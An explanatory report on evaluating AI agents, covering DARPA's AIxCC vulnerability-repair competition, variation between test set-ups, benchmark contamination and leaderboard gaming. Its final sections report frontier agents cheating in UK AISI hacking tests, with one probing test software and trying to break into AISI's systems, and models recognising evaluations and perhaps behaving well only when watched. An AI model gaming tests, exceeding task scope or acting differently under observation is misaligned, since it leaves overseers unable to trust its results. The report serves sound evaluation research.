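From 2023 to 2025, DARPA applied its competition format to software in the AI Cyber Challenge (AIxCC). It asked teams to build AI agents that find and repair security flaws in open-source programs without human help. DARPA calls such an agent, together with its scaffold, a *cyber reasoning system*. An earlier DARPA contest for these systems, which ended in 2016, used simplified programs on an artificial platform, whereas AIxCC used real programs, including curl, which transfers data over the internet, and Wireshark, which analyses network traffic.

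Software avoids much of what made the robot contests hard to run fairly, because every team can get an exact copy of the same program and nobody has to reset it after an attempt. AIxCC therefore helps to separate the robot contests' hardware problems from those caused by the contest format.

### How the final worked

The rules are in DARPA's *AIxCC Final Competition Procedures and Scoring Guide* (2025). The fullest account of what happened comes from Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, an analysis by organisers and members of three of the teams. The final worked like this:

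1. The organisers prepared 24 open-source projects, most of them with planted flaws, 63 in all. They wrote most of these by hand and used past flaws only as inspiration, so that a model couldn't simply remember the answer.
2. Teams took part in three unscored practice rounds, which let both sides fix problems.
3. For the scored round, each team had $85,000 to spend on cloud computing and $50,000 on commercial AI models. Anything a system submitted after exceeding a budget didn't count.
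4. When the round opened, DARPA locked the teams out of their own systems. The systems could reach the competition's server, approved AI models and the files needed to build the programs, but not the rest of the internet.
5. For about 143 hours, the organisers sent out tasks in batches. Some covered a whole program and others only a recent change to it.
6. Before each deadline, a system could submit *proofs*, which are inputs that make the program crash, and *patches*, which repair the flaw. It could also judge whether warnings from other security tools were correct.
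7. The organisers tested each patch against the proofs from all teams, as well as their own, and checked that the program still worked. They also reviewed patches by hand after the competition, according to *PatchIsland* (2026).

All finalists had to release their code afterwards.

The competition used altered versions of public programs such as curl, so a system could have compared them with the originals to see what the organisers had changed. DARPA warned teams that such comparisons would probably lead to disqualification, and it blocked most internet access during the run. No robot contest has needed such a rule; in 2005, DARPA could close the desert to the teams.

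### The scoring rule

A system's score for one task was

$$\bigl[1-(1-r)^4\bigr]\,(V+R+S+B)$$

where *r* is the share of its submissions that were accurate. *V* stands for proofs, worth up to 2 points each, *R* for patches, worth up to 6, and *S* for judging warnings, worth up to 1. These values fell steadily to half by the deadline. *B* stands for *bundles*, in which a system states that a certain patch fixes the flaw shown by a certain proof, or matches a certain warning. A correct bundle earned up to 7 points, and an incorrect one lost points.

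A system that finds and repairs a flaw halfway through the time allowed gets 1.5 points for the proof, 4.5 for the patch, and 3 (half their sum) for bundling them, for a total of 9. If it also submits one useless patch, three of its four submissions are accurate and it still gets 8.96 points. With nine useless patches, it gets 6.2. DARPA wanted to allow some mistakes without rewarding mass guessing.

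### Results

Nearly 40 systems entered the semifinal in August 2024. According to DARPA (2024), together they found 22 planted flaws in five projects and repaired 15, and also found one real flaw in the database program SQLite. Seven teams went on to the final.

In the final, the systems together found 54 of the 63 planted flaws, or 86%, and repaired 43. DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025) gives the semifinal rates as 37% found and 25% repaired. It also says teams patched 68% of the flaws they identified, but the 43 repaired flaws are 68% of all those planted and 80% of those found.

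The systems almost certainly improved, but these percentages don't measure by how much, because the final had different flaws, new rules and newer AI models. DARPA's *Open Source Archive* contains the finalists' semifinal systems, so somebody could in principle run the old systems on the new flaws. The 86% is a combined result. The winner submitted 43 correct proofs, so it found at most 68% of the planted flaws by itself, and a software project that adopts one system should expect a rate closer to 68%.

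Zhang and colleagues give these results for the teams:

| Team | Final score | Points for proofs | Points for patches | Patches accepted | Spent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Team Atlanta | 392.8 | 79.6 | 171.0 | 84% | $103,300 |
| Trail of Bits | 219.4 | 52.4 | 100.9 | 79% | $39,600 |
| Theori | 210.7 | 54.3 | 101.6 | 32% | $31,800 |
| All You Need IS A Fuzzing Brain | 153.7 | 52.3 | 68.8 | 23% | $75,400 |
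| Shellphish | 135.9 | 47.8 | 54.3 | 100% | $57,800 |
| 42-b3yond-6ug | 105.0 | 70.1 | 14.2 | 75% | $39,800 |
| Lacrosse | 9.6 | 1.5 | 4.9 | 33% | $7,800 |

The top three won $4 million, $3 million and $1.5 million.

Every team also found at least one real flaw that the organisers hadn't planted. DARPA announced 18 of these, while Zhang and colleagues count 25, of which teams patched 12. OpenSSF, a foundation for open-source security, reports that the outside firm Ada Logics reproduced and confirmed 27 issues.

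DARPA's widely quoted cost of $152 per task is hard to reconcile with the other figures. DARPA's *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation* defines it as the cost of one successful proof, patch, judgement or bundle, and puts total spending at $359,000. That would require about 2,360 successes, but Zhang and colleagues count only 590 distinct submissions, including incorrect ones. Duplicates may explain the gap, since Lacrosse alone submitted more than 1,200 proofs of a single flaw. The winner spent about $3,300 per accepted patch, not counting the cost of building the system, which is a more useful figure for a software project.

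### A full disk and second place

Zhang and colleagues attribute most of the gap in scores to how stable each team's system was. Trail of Bits and Theori were competitive early on but stalled partway through, probably because of a Wireshark task that needed about a terabyte of disk space. Lacrosse's central computer ran out of memory and never recovered. 42-b3yond-6ug earned almost as many points for proofs as the winner but came sixth because it lost most of its patch points to a bug in its submission program. Even the winner's system failed silently on every task from one Java project.

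Many of the people who wrote this analysis were on Team Atlanta, whose system kept running, so they had some reason to stress reliability. But they used the official competition records and worked with the organisers. They also admit that the exact causes are uncertain, because teams uploaded only selected logs.

Reliability is worth testing because an agent that crashes on the third day is of little use. But a single score doesn't show whether a system failed because it couldn't repair a flaw or because it had run out of disk space. RoboCup@Home's navigation scores had the same problem.

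To separate the two, Zhang and colleagues tested simpler methods on the same flaws in the laboratory. Ordinary *fuzzing*, which feeds a program many automatically varied inputs, found 34 of the 63. Two general repair agents, which received a proof for each flaw, correctly repaired 31 and 33. The researchers conclude that a system that applied these methods reliably throughout the final would have placed in the top three. The comparison serves the same purpose as LAGR's baseline program, but it came only after the competition.

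DARPA ran each system only once in the scored round. Trail of Bits beat Theori by 8.7 points, but a system could earn 12 points by immediately finding, repairing and bundling a single flaw. One more flaw could therefore have reversed their order and the $1.5 million difference in their prize money.

More runs would have made the 2015 robot finals much longer, but AIxCC's organisers had less reason to do only one. Going by what the teams spent, a second run of all seven systems would have cost about $360,000 in computing and model use, compared with $29.5 million in prizes over the whole competition. The organisers could also have run several copies of each system at once, although limits on how fast each system could query the AI models might have made this difficult. Even three runs would have given some idea of how much of each score was due to luck.

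### Rerunning the systems

DARPA released the seven systems, the tasks and the scoring program. This is far more than outsiders ever got from a robot contest, but they still couldn't easily repeat the final.

In *OSS-CRS*, Chin, Kim and colleagues (2026) examined the released code more than six months later and found all seven systems "largely unusable" outside their original teams. Each depended on the competition's cloud set-up, which the organisers had shut down. The winning system needed more than 20 virtual machines and 42 tebibytes of storage. Four teams had published either a simpler version, which isn't the system that competed, or instructions for running their system locally.

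Chin and colleagues, several of whom had worked on the winning system, built a common framework for running such systems on an ordinary computer. They moved the winning system to it and found ten previously unknown flaws in eight projects. This shows that the system's methods work outside the competition, but it isn't a test of the competition's result, because the projects and conditions were different.

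The AI models are another obstacle, because a laboratory can store an old robot but can't keep a commercial model that the provider has withdrawn. Zhang and colleagues wanted to test the coding agent Claude Code as it had been at the time of the contest, but they had to use the closest version still available.

### Planted flaws and real ones

The organisers planted flaws because they needed to know the right answers, and because old flaws may appear in models' training data. *Discovery or Memorization?*, a later benchmark paper, says that planted flaws give reproducible tests with clear success criteria but may not show whether a model can find real ones. *SWE-Test* (2026) says that artificial flaws rarely match the structure and depth of real ones.

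AIxCC's planted flaws are open to this criticism. Daniel Stenberg, curl's lead developer, examined the six planted in curl in *AIxCC curl details*, a post on daniel.haxx.se. Three were in code supporting invented internet protocols, one of them called "totallyfineprotocl". He found all six "rather straight forward" and suspected that many current tools would spot them. Curl had fewer than a tenth of the planted flaws, and he hadn't studied the other projects closely. But Zhang and colleagues report that planted backdoors in three different projects carried a "flag" label and that a system only had to delete the backdoors.

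The real flaws are better evidence that the systems had learned something useful. After the final, DARPA offered the teams another $1.4 million to find and repair flaws in important software. By March 2026 they had found 83 in more than 30 projects and earned $830,000, according to Cybersecurity Dive. But the teams first had to adapt their systems to look for real flaws, accept a wider range of inputs and write reports that people could read. So the versions DARPA tested were partly fitted to the competition, and the 83 flaws show what the teams could do after more work, with newer models available, rather than what those versions could do.

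### How teams built for the formula

The scoring rule counted duplicate patches against accuracy but not duplicate proofs, so every team submitted new proofs as soon as possible, and four teams calculated the smallest set of patches that would cover all their proofs. Three teams also wrote patches for suspected flaws they couldn't prove, but held them back to limit the penalty. Theori waited at least 45 minutes, and Lacrosse waited until half an hour before the deadline.

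Software maintainers would want some of this too, since they don't want to read five patches for one flaw, but some of it only made sense in the contest. Five of the 13 warnings were false alarms. Three teams called a warning correct only if it matched their own findings, and never called one false. Trail of Bits judged one warning, while 42-b3yond-6ug judged all 13 and got ten right. A maintainer with hundreds of warnings mainly needs to know which ones to ignore, and the three teams' systems were designed not to identify those.

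Bundles were meant to test whether a system could determine how its findings were related. lkmidas (2025), a member of 42-b3yond-6ug, called them a risky bonus. Most systems wrote a patch in response to a proof, so the link between the two was already established. Bad patches caused seven of the eight bundle failures. Bundles earned about a quarter of all points, and most of those points rewarded a correct patch a second time.

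The rule for scoring patches worked better. In the semifinal, a team could score for repairing a flaw only if it had found the flaw itself. For the final, DARPA dropped this condition and tested each patch against every team's proofs that the flaw existed. A patch that blocked only the crash its own system had found would fail if another team had triggered the same flaw in a different way.

Manual review was still necessary to catch wrong patches that the automatic checks missed. Zhang and colleagues tested the two general repair agents and found that, of the patches that passed every automatic check, 38% from one agent and 46% from the other were wrong. Some stopped the crash without fixing its cause, and one made an image library produce the wrong colours at the edges of pictures.

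### What they would change

Team Atlanta says it felt more relief than excitement when it won, because the long run had demanded "extreme engineering reliability". Zhang and colleagues therefore want future organisers to record each system's intermediate results and decisions, so that researchers can find out why a system failed. They also suggest that organisers enter their own baseline systems.

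They propose separate tracks for openly available models and for small budgets, since few volunteer projects can spend hundreds of dollars on one task. They would also like organisers to work with open-source projects from the start to plan how people will use the systems afterwards. Stenberg advises making the flaws harder, for example by altering real ones from a program's past so that a model can't simply recall them. He concedes this would mean more work for the organisers.

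## Repeating a result: variation between robot sites and between agent test set-ups

Robot scores have changed for many reasons unrelated to the program under test. In RoboChallenge, a policy's score depended on where testers put the objects. In DARPA's walking programme, the same code behaved differently on supposedly identical boards. RB2's two laboratories got scores 20% apart for the same pouring experiment. In EUROBENCH's exoskeleton tests, the wearer was part of every measurement.

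Organisers have tried three ways to deal with differences between sites. RoboChallenge had testers match the scene to a reference image. NIST had people copy the apparatus. RoboArena and RoboColosseum averaged results over many sites so that no single site decided the outcome, though results still varied between sites. Averaging worked fairly well for two of RoboColosseum's robots but badly for the cheapest, the SO-101.

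### Robot tests in a kit

In 2026 several groups combined the first two remedies by publishing plans for a complete test bench. *VLA-REPLICA* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes one that costs about $1,050. An SO-101 arm sits inside a photographer's light box, which keeps the lighting the same in any room. The builder lines up the cameras by laying their live picture over one from the original bench, and places the objects in the same way. Self-built arms differ slightly in their motors' zero positions, so a calibration converts each joint angle into the right command for that arm.

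Huang and colleagues also had a person new to the benchmark build a second bench at another location from the instructions. They ran four policies on it. ACT is a small policy trained only on the kit's demonstrations, and the other three are VLAs. The table gives average success rates on familiar tasks and on versions of them with new colours or numbers of repetitions.

| Policy | Familiar, original bench | Familiar, second bench | Changed, original bench | Changed, second bench |
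|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACT | 21% | 22% | 8% | 10% |
| SmolVLA | 29% | 28% | 27% | 25% |
| π0 | 32% | 32% | 30% | 33% |
| π0.5 | 53% | 54% | 39% | 38% |

This is good evidence that a rebuilt bench can give similar average scores, but a second try would probably match less closely. On the familiar tasks, the original bench's scores had a standard deviation of 3 to 8 points between rounds of tests, and the second bench had only one round, so a real difference of several points could have gone unnoticed. Scores on individual tasks matched less well. For example, π0.5 stacked blocks in 33% of rollouts on the original bench and in three out of five on the second. The same research group was responsible for both benches, and no outside laboratory has confirmed the result yet.

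The group's other experiments show how closely a copy has to match the original set-up. When they moved the arm's wrist camera 2 centimetres to the left, π0.5's success rate at folding a towel fell from 100% to 40%, and ACT's fell from 60% to 40%. A laboratory with a slightly misplaced camera would have concluded that the two policies were equally good at this task. Turning off the light box hurt ACT more, cutting its success rate to 7%, while π0.5's fell only to 73%. Testing two policies side by side doesn't cancel out the effects of such faults, because each fault hurts one policy more than the other.

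Two other kits haven't been through the same trial. *UMI-Bench 1.0* (Wang, Duan and colleagues, 2026) specifies a table with a grid of 5-centimetre squares and a file that records where each object goes. These are meant to let other sites rebuild the bench, but the paper's listed contributions don't include a test at a second site. *ArmnetBench v0.1* (2026) covers 2,518 rollouts by seven policies on three low-cost benches in one room. All the policies did each task on the same bench, which makes the comparison between them fairer but doesn't show whether two benches would give the same score. Conditions also changed during the tests. A carton and some velcro wore down, and one bench's front camera was misaligned for every policy except MolmoAct2.

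ArmnetBench and VLA-REPLICA happen to share six policies, the same model of arm and the same number of demonstrations per task. π0.5 came first on both, and 11 of the 15 pairs of policies ranked in the same order, compared with the seven or eight expected by chance. But MolmoAct2 came third of the six on one and fifth on the other. The tasks and the training differed, so this comparison can't show how much of the disagreement came from the test benches.

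### Comparing laboratories

Measurement scientists have a standard way to find out how much laboratories disagree. An organiser sends the same sample to several laboratories, and each measures it repeatedly by the same written method without seeing the others' results. The organiser then separates two kinds of variation:

$$s_R^2 = s_r^2 + s_L^2$$

Here *s<sub>r</sub>* describes repeatability and is the standard deviation of repeated results within a laboratory. The standard deviation of the laboratories' long-run averages is *s<sub>L</sub>*. Reproducibility is described by *s<sub>R</sub>*, the standard deviation of a single result that could come from any of the laboratories.

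Suppose an AI agent's score has a standard deviation of 1.5 points between runs in one laboratory, and the laboratories' averages have a standard deviation of 3 points. A single result from a random laboratory then has a standard deviation of about 3.4 points. Averaging ten runs from that laboratory lowers this only to about 3.0, because repeating a test in one place can't reduce the differences between places. Gläßer and colleagues' drawer tests had the same problem with repeated attempts on one shelf.

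A robot is an awkward test sample to send from one laboratory to another. An agent should be ideal for this, because each laboratory can receive an exact copy of the scaffold, the tasks and, if the developer releases it, the model. If every laboratory runs identical software, you might expect *s<sub>L</sub>* to be zero.

### What varies in an agent test

The same agent can get different scores on repeated runs, even on the same computer. A language model writes one *token* (a word or part of a word) at a time and usually picks each one partly at random. A setting called *temperature* controls how random the choice is. At temperature zero the model should always pick the most probable token and so give the same answer every time.

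Repeating the same test on an agent can produce a different result. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from NAAIMES, an international network of government AI testing bodies, gives one reason: the company hosting a model processes requests in batches. Batching can change how the computer rounds its calculations, and when two tokens are almost equally probable, a tiny rounding difference can determine which one is chosen. This might change one word in a chat, but it may lead an agent to open a different file, which affects every later step.

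Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, measured how much scores vary between runs, using three models and two scaffolds in 60,000 attempts at SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming problems. A single-run score varied by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points depending on which run they picked, and the standard deviation was above 1.5 points even at temperature zero. Most papers report one run, so a claimed improvement of 2 or 3 points may be noise.

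The number of full runs that each of two agents needs is roughly

$$n \approx \frac{2\,(1.96+0.84)^2\,\sigma^2}{d^2}$$

where *σ* is the standard deviation between runs and *d* is the difference to detect, at the 5% significance level and with an 80% chance of success. With *σ* at 1.5 points, detecting a 2-point difference takes about nine runs per agent, and a 1-point difference about 35. This covers only differences on the same 500 problems. It doesn't show which agent would do better on other problems.

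#### Memory and processors

A coding agent installs programs and runs tests, so its score also depends on the computer it works on. Anthropic ran Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of tasks that agents do by typing commands, with six allowances of computing resources. According to *Quantifying Infrastructure Noise in Agentic Coding Evals*, the scores with the largest and smallest allowances differed by 6 percentage points (*p* < 0.01). The gap between the top models on a leaderboard is often smaller than that.

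The resource allowance affected results in two ways. With a strict memory limit, the system may stop a program that exceeds the limit only briefly, and the agent then fails for a reason unrelated to its ability. Raising the allowance to three times what each task specified cut such infrastructure errors from 5.8% to 2.1%, while the rise in scores was small enough to be chance. Beyond that point, extra resources helped agents solve problems they couldn't solve before, according to ZenML's summary of the findings, *Infrastructure Noise in Agentic Coding Evaluations* (2026). For example, an agent with plenty of memory can install a large software package that handles most of the task. Two laboratories that use the same agent and tasks but different allowances are therefore giving somewhat different tests.

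#### Scaffolds and internet access

Scores also differ because developers often test models with their own scaffolds. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor and Stroebl, 2025) presents a standard program for running agent tests on hundreds of virtual machines at once. It reports 21,730 runs with nine models on nine benchmarks, varying the scaffold as well as the model. Sharing one program removes many of the bugs that appear when each laboratory writes its own. It also makes surprising results easier to trust, such as the finding that more reasoning effort lowered accuracy in most runs.

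However, a standard scaffold can fail to show the best current abilities. Epoch AI, a research group that runs its own benchmarks, points out that testing these abilities requires products such as Claude Code, which makes results harder to reproduce. It also reports that OpenAI tested two of its models on only 477 of the 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified because of infrastructure difficulties. If a model solves 70% of the 477, its score on all 500 could be between about 67% and 71%.

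Internet access can matter even more. Cursor, which makes a coding tool, tested two models on SWE-bench Pro, another set of programming problems. It then hid each project's later history and restricted internet access so agents couldn't look up the published fix. Claude Opus 4.8 Max fell from 87.1% to 73.0%, and Cursor's own model, Composer 2.5, fell from 74.7% to 54.0%. As with the robot camera and the light box, the change affected one system more than the other, and the gap between the models grew from 12 points to 19.

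#### Models and websites that change

Many laboratories use models through hosting companies, and NAAIMES warns that the same model can have materially different abilities on different hosts. One host may accept only shorter inputs, and another may store the model's numbers less precisely to save memory. A faulty configuration can also weaken a model in ways that an average score doesn't reveal.

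Live websites cause a similar problem. An agent that has to buy a train ticket on a real site faces a different task after the site moves a button or the train sells out. Testers can instead use a saved copy of the site, which stays the same but gradually becomes less like the sites people use.

### The joint exercise of 2025

In July 2025, the network behind the NAAIMES guidance, then called the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, published its third joint exercise, its first on agents. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) gives the full results. The exercise had two parts.

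The first part tested agents in nine languages to see whether they would commit fraud or leak sensitive information. Singapore ran the main tests for everyone. Other members translated the tasks and judged what the agents had done, so this part compared judges more than test sites. France and Korea also ran their own variations.

The second part was closer to a comparison between laboratories. The UK, the EU's AI Office and Australia ran two openly available models, labelled E and F in the report, on 119 hacking puzzles from two benchmarks, Cybench and the easier Intercode. They agreed on a baseline of temperature 0.7, ten attempts per puzzle, up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt, and the same tools. Each institute then varied different settings.

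With three institutes running the same models on the same puzzles, the baseline could have provided an estimate of *s<sub>L</sub>*. But its purpose was to check that the set-ups were consistent, and Seah and colleagues give scores by model, benchmark and setting, not by institute. Readers therefore can't tell how closely the three agreed. And because each institute varied different settings, part of an apparent effect of a setting could really be a difference between institutes. In fairness, UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise* explains that the main aim was to learn about methods. (UK AISI is the British government's AI Security Institute.)

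#### Where the results differed

Most settings mattered less than the institutes had expected. Doubling the token limit produced almost no extra successes. When testers removed the tool for running Python programs, agents often ran Python through another tool.

Temperature was the exception. As it rose from 0.55 to 1.15, Model E's average score on Intercode fell by about 39%, while Model F was much less sensitive. Seah and colleagues think this is because Model F also used two settings that rule out improbable tokens, which Model E didn't. A laboratory that copied only another's reported temperature could therefore get quite different results. The report's list of key findings mistakenly describes Model F as the more sensitive one, and UK AISI's summary repeats the mistake.

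Repeated attempts at the same puzzle often ended differently. Model F solved 45 of Intercode's 79 puzzles on some attempts and failed them on others, and Model E did so on 39. The uncertainty in the scores barely shrank after about five attempts per puzzle. More attempts can't remove the uncertainty that comes from having only 119 puzzles.

Errors in the test caused some failures. A keyword search found signs of trouble in the test environment in 40% of Model F's failed attempts and 13% of Model E's. One puzzle's instructions referred to a file called "encrypt.txt" when the real file was "encrypt.py", which caused four of ten attempts to fail. Copies of the software contain the same mistakes, so laboratories that run the same faulty puzzle will tend to get the same misleadingly low score, and their agreement wouldn't expose this systematic error.

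In the fraud and leakage tests, judges were a large source of variation. Two AI models judged alongside people. Depending on the language, one disagreed with the human verdict in 15% to 36% of cases and the other in 23% to 41%. People also disagreed with each other, for instance about whether an agent may send personal data to a doctor without removing the name. The teams even seem to have calculated pass rates differently, as Canada's contribution gives Model A's rate in English as 57.1% and France's gives 60%. The report doesn't explain the difference, but the two teams may have treated unclear cases differently.

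### Remedies that carry over to agents

DARPA's LAGR programme ran a baseline program on every new course. Agent testers can do the same with a reference agent, an openly available model with a simple scaffold that never changes. Every laboratory would run it alongside the agent under test. This is easier with software than with robots, because a stored model doesn't wear out.

Suppose a hosted model scores 70% in March and 64% in June, with enough runs to rule out chance. If the reference agent's score has also dropped by 6 points, the set-up has probably changed; if it has stayed the same, the hosted model is more likely to have changed. This method fails when a change to the set-up affects only one of the two, as extra memory might if the reference agent never uses it. Running two or three quite different reference agents would reduce this risk.

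NAAIMES also recommends comparing early results with the developer's published scores and investigating large differences. This can catch a badly configured model. But an evaluator who keeps adjusting the set-up until the scores match no longer has an independent measurement. A reference agent avoids this problem because the evaluator doesn't need the developer's figures.

Keeping records is also easier with software. NAAIMES asks evaluators to save the model version, the host, the exact version of the test code, all settings and the full logs. It excludes agent tests from this guidance but says many of the same practices apply to them. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) says the network will give agents particular attention in its next guidance. The studies above suggest also recording memory and processor limits, internet access,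 and every setting that affects how the model picks tokens.

Agent tests can use repeated runs, as robot tests do, and repetition is far more practical for agents because nobody has to put objects back in place between runs. Paired comparisons also work for agents. If two agents attempt the same tasks on the same kind of machine during the same hours, differences in task difficulty and many temporary faults affect both. Cursor's results show the limit of this method, so a laboratory should repeat an important comparison with a second set-up, such as one without internet access, before it reports how far one agent is ahead.

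Agent testers don't need the reference images, light boxes or camera calibration used for robots, because a test program can restore every file exactly to its starting state. They also have less reason to repeat a test at a hundred sites, since they can deliberately vary the memory limit or the scaffold at one site. An occasional trial at another laboratory is still useful for finding differences that nobody thought to record.

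The model is often the hardest part of an agent test set-up to reproduce. The developer or host of a closed model decides which version users get and can change or withdraw it, as Zhang and colleagues found with Claude Code after AIxCC.

Evaluators can detect some changes to a model by running a small fixed set of tasks several times at the start of a test and again at the end. If the model's scores differ by more than chance would explain while the reference agent's scores stay level, the results in between may come from two versions of the model. Evaluators can't rerun the earlier version unless the developer has kept it available.

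## Overfitting to the test venue, in robots and in AI agents

A system can do well at a test site for reasons that vanish when it goes elsewhere. This has happened to robots in four ways:

- **Tuning to fixed features of the site.** RoboCup teams found the ball by looking for an orange patch, until the league changed the ball.
- **Repeated submission to the same test.** RoboChallenge starts every entry from the same scenes, so a developer could keep entering variants until one happened to suit them.
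- **Discretion by interested testers.** RoboChallenge testers who had developed a policy put the box where the policy tended to succeed.
- **Design for the rules of the event.** At DARPA's 2015 finals, teams drilled their operators to earn points that DARPA had meant for autonomous robots.

All four can affect tests of AI agents. Repeated submission is a bigger danger for agents than for robots because it is easier. RoboChallenge's staff have to set up and run every test by hand, but a developer can run an agent through a public software test as often as its budget allows, without anyone else seeing the attempts.

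### Choosing the best of many tries

Suppose a developer has *k* versions of an agent, and they are all equally good. Each would solve a share *p* of all tasks of a certain kind. The developer runs every version on the same test of *n* tasks and publishes only the highest score. If chance affects each version separately, the published score will on average be about

$$p + m_k\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

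The square root is the standard deviation of a single score, and *m<sub>k</sub>* is how many standard deviations above the average the highest of *k* scores tends to lie. For agents that truly solve 50% of tasks, this gives:

| Versions tried | *m<sub>k</sub>* | Average published score, 100 tasks | Average published score, 500 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| 3 | 0.85 | 54.2% | 51.9% |
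| 10 | 1.54 | 57.7% | 53.4% |
| 27 | 2.00 | 60.0% | 54.5% |
| 100 | 2.51 | 62.5% | 55.6% |

On a new set of tasks, the winning version would score only about 50%. If a rival entered an agent that truly solves 55% of tasks, and entered it only once, it would lose to the best of the ten versions on the 100-task test about two times in three.

The table shows the worst case for equally good versions, because real versions of one agent tend to fail on the same tasks. If their scores correlate at 0.75, the inflation is half what the table shows.

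Developers also use each score to decide what to try next, which can inflate scores more than picking a winner does. *The reusable holdout* (Dwork and colleagues, 2015) showed this with generated data that had 10,000 measurements per example and labels set by coin toss, so no program could predict the labels more than 50% of the time. A simulated analyst kept the measurements that seemed useful in both the training data and the held-out data, and combined them into one prediction. Its accuracy on the held-out data was above 60%, because each measurement had matched the labels slightly too often by luck, and combining hundreds of them added up their small effects.

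Their remedy was to put a program between the analyst and the held-out data. If a method scores about the same on the training and held-out data, the program returns only the training score. Otherwise, it returns the held-out score with random noise added. The analyst learns whether a method has overfitted, but very little about the held-out examples.

This kind of overfitting was milder than many people feared, at least in image recognition. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht and colleagues (2019) collected new test pictures for two benchmarks by following the original procedures. Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percentage points on the new ImageNet pictures, but the models stayed in nearly the same order, and the better models led by even more than before. If a decade of repeated testing had caused the drop, the later models should have gained less on the new pictures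 than on the old. Recht and colleagues thought it more likely that the new pictures were slightly harder.

This is good evidence about image classifiers of the 2010s, but it doesn't carry over well to language models. Developers trained those classifiers on a fixed set of pictures, separate from the test, whereas language models learn from a large part of the public internet, which may include the test and its answers.

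### Answers in the training data

SWE-bench Verified takes its 500 problems from real bugs in 12 open-source Python projects. An agent gets the bug report and the code as it was before the repair, and hidden tests check its solution. OpenAI put the set together in 2024 with the help of software engineers, but stopped reporting scores on it in February 2026. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives two reasons.

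The models had been trained on some of the problems. OpenAI used GPT-5 to prompt three models from three companies, for up to 15 turns per problem, to test what they had memorized. All three could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the problem text for some problems. In one case, Gemini 3 Flash reproduced both the description and the fix when given only the problem's number.

The other reason was faulty tests. Engineers reviewed 138 problems that an older model, o3, had not solved consistently in 64 attempts, and found serious faults in 59.4% of them. Some tests required details that weren't in the bug report. One required a function called "get_annotation", so it rejected any correct solution that used another name.

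The 59.4% applies only to the hard problems that OpenAI selected. It comes to 82 problems, or about 16% of the benchmark's 500. The best published score was 80.9%, which leaves about 95 problems unsolved, so many of the remaining failures could be due to flaws in the benchmark.

Each fault makes the other worse. Only a model that has memorized the repair can supply the name of a hidden function and pass. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible, and its written reasoning on one of them included memorized information about when the project had introduced the setting that the tests required. A higher score on such tasks may therefore reflect better memory of the project rather than better programming.

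OpenAI's audit proves that exposure happened and that it can help, but not how many points any model gained from memory. So small differences between models' scores can't be interpreted. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* now labels the benchmark "Flawed", though Epoch AI still lists results for 484 of the problems.

OpenAI recommended a newer set, SWE-bench Pro, where the same questioning revealed fewer and milder cases of recall. OpenAI reports that the best score on the set's 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% within eight months. Models improved a great deal in that time, but agents could also find published repairs online without having memorized them. Cursor found that scores on the set dropped sharply when agents could no longer look up those repairs.

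### Private entries on a public leaderboard

Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard that started in 2023, shows a user two anonymous answers to the same prompt and asks which is better. It turns the votes into ratings with the Bradley-Terry model, as RoboArena later did for robots. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that Chatbot Arena let some companies test many model variants privately and publish only the score they chose. The paper counted 27 private variants from Meta in the run-up to Llama 4, and ten from Google in the first three months of 2025.

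They then entered two identical copies of one model, which got ratings of 1052 and 1069, with four other models ranked between them. The margins of error were about 21 points either way, so chance could easily produce a 17-point gap. But if those margins are 95% intervals, publishing only the best score from 27 identical copies would raise the rating by about 21 points on average. Real variants also differ in quality, so their scores would vary more. Two versions of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models in between.

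(Singh and colleagues also simulated the advantage, but they give its size as about 100 points for ten variants in one place and about 50 for 20 in another. The trial with identical copies is easier to trust.)

Developers also got data from their private entries. Singh and colleagues trained a model on a mixture in which 70% of the examples came from the Arena. It won 49.9% of comparisons on a test with Arena-like prompts, up from 23.5% with no Arena data. It gained little on other tasks, much like a robot whose walk has been tuned to one carpet.

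Most of the researchers worked for Cohere, whose own models compete on the leaderboard and had fewer private entries. They disclose this, and readers don't need their data to check the argument about picking the best score.

### Passing the check without doing the task

A robot in DARPA's finals could fall out of its vehicle and still get full credit for getting out. An AI agent can look for such gaps in the scoring by itself. UK AISI checked for this behaviour in tests where an agent must break into a simulated computer system and find a hidden string of characters. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* counts an action as cheating if it breaks the rules or leaves the scope of the task to reach the goal by a shortcut.

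*Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that all five frontier models tested tried to cheat some of the time. They searched the internet for solutions, attacked the machine they were running on, or probed the test software to see if it would leak the answer. In one case, AISI had misconfigured a task, which made it impossible to solve. The agent ran code on an outside service to try to get into AISI's systems, and set off a security alert.

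More capable models didn't cheat more often, which suggests the way a developer trains a model matters more than its ability. Asking the agents afterwards didn't help much, because they said their cheating was wrong less than half the time. AISI instead used another AI model to flag suspicious runs, and staff read the transcripts before publishing any score. AISI believes no successful cheating got into its published results, but it can't rule out unnoticed cases.

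*A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) covers a report that the latest models from OpenAI and Anthropic are far less likely to cheat on complex tasks. However, they may be avoiding cheating only when they suspect that someone is testing them.

### Models that recognise a test

None of the robots in the earlier contests could distinguish a test from ordinary work, so any fitting to the venue came from their developers, who could. A language model can often detect from its input text that it is being tested, and it may then act differently without anyone having planned this.

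AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) includes findings on this from pre-release tests. In one of these tests, according to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控* (2026), Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of episodes whether it might be under evaluation. Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that evaluators were reading it.

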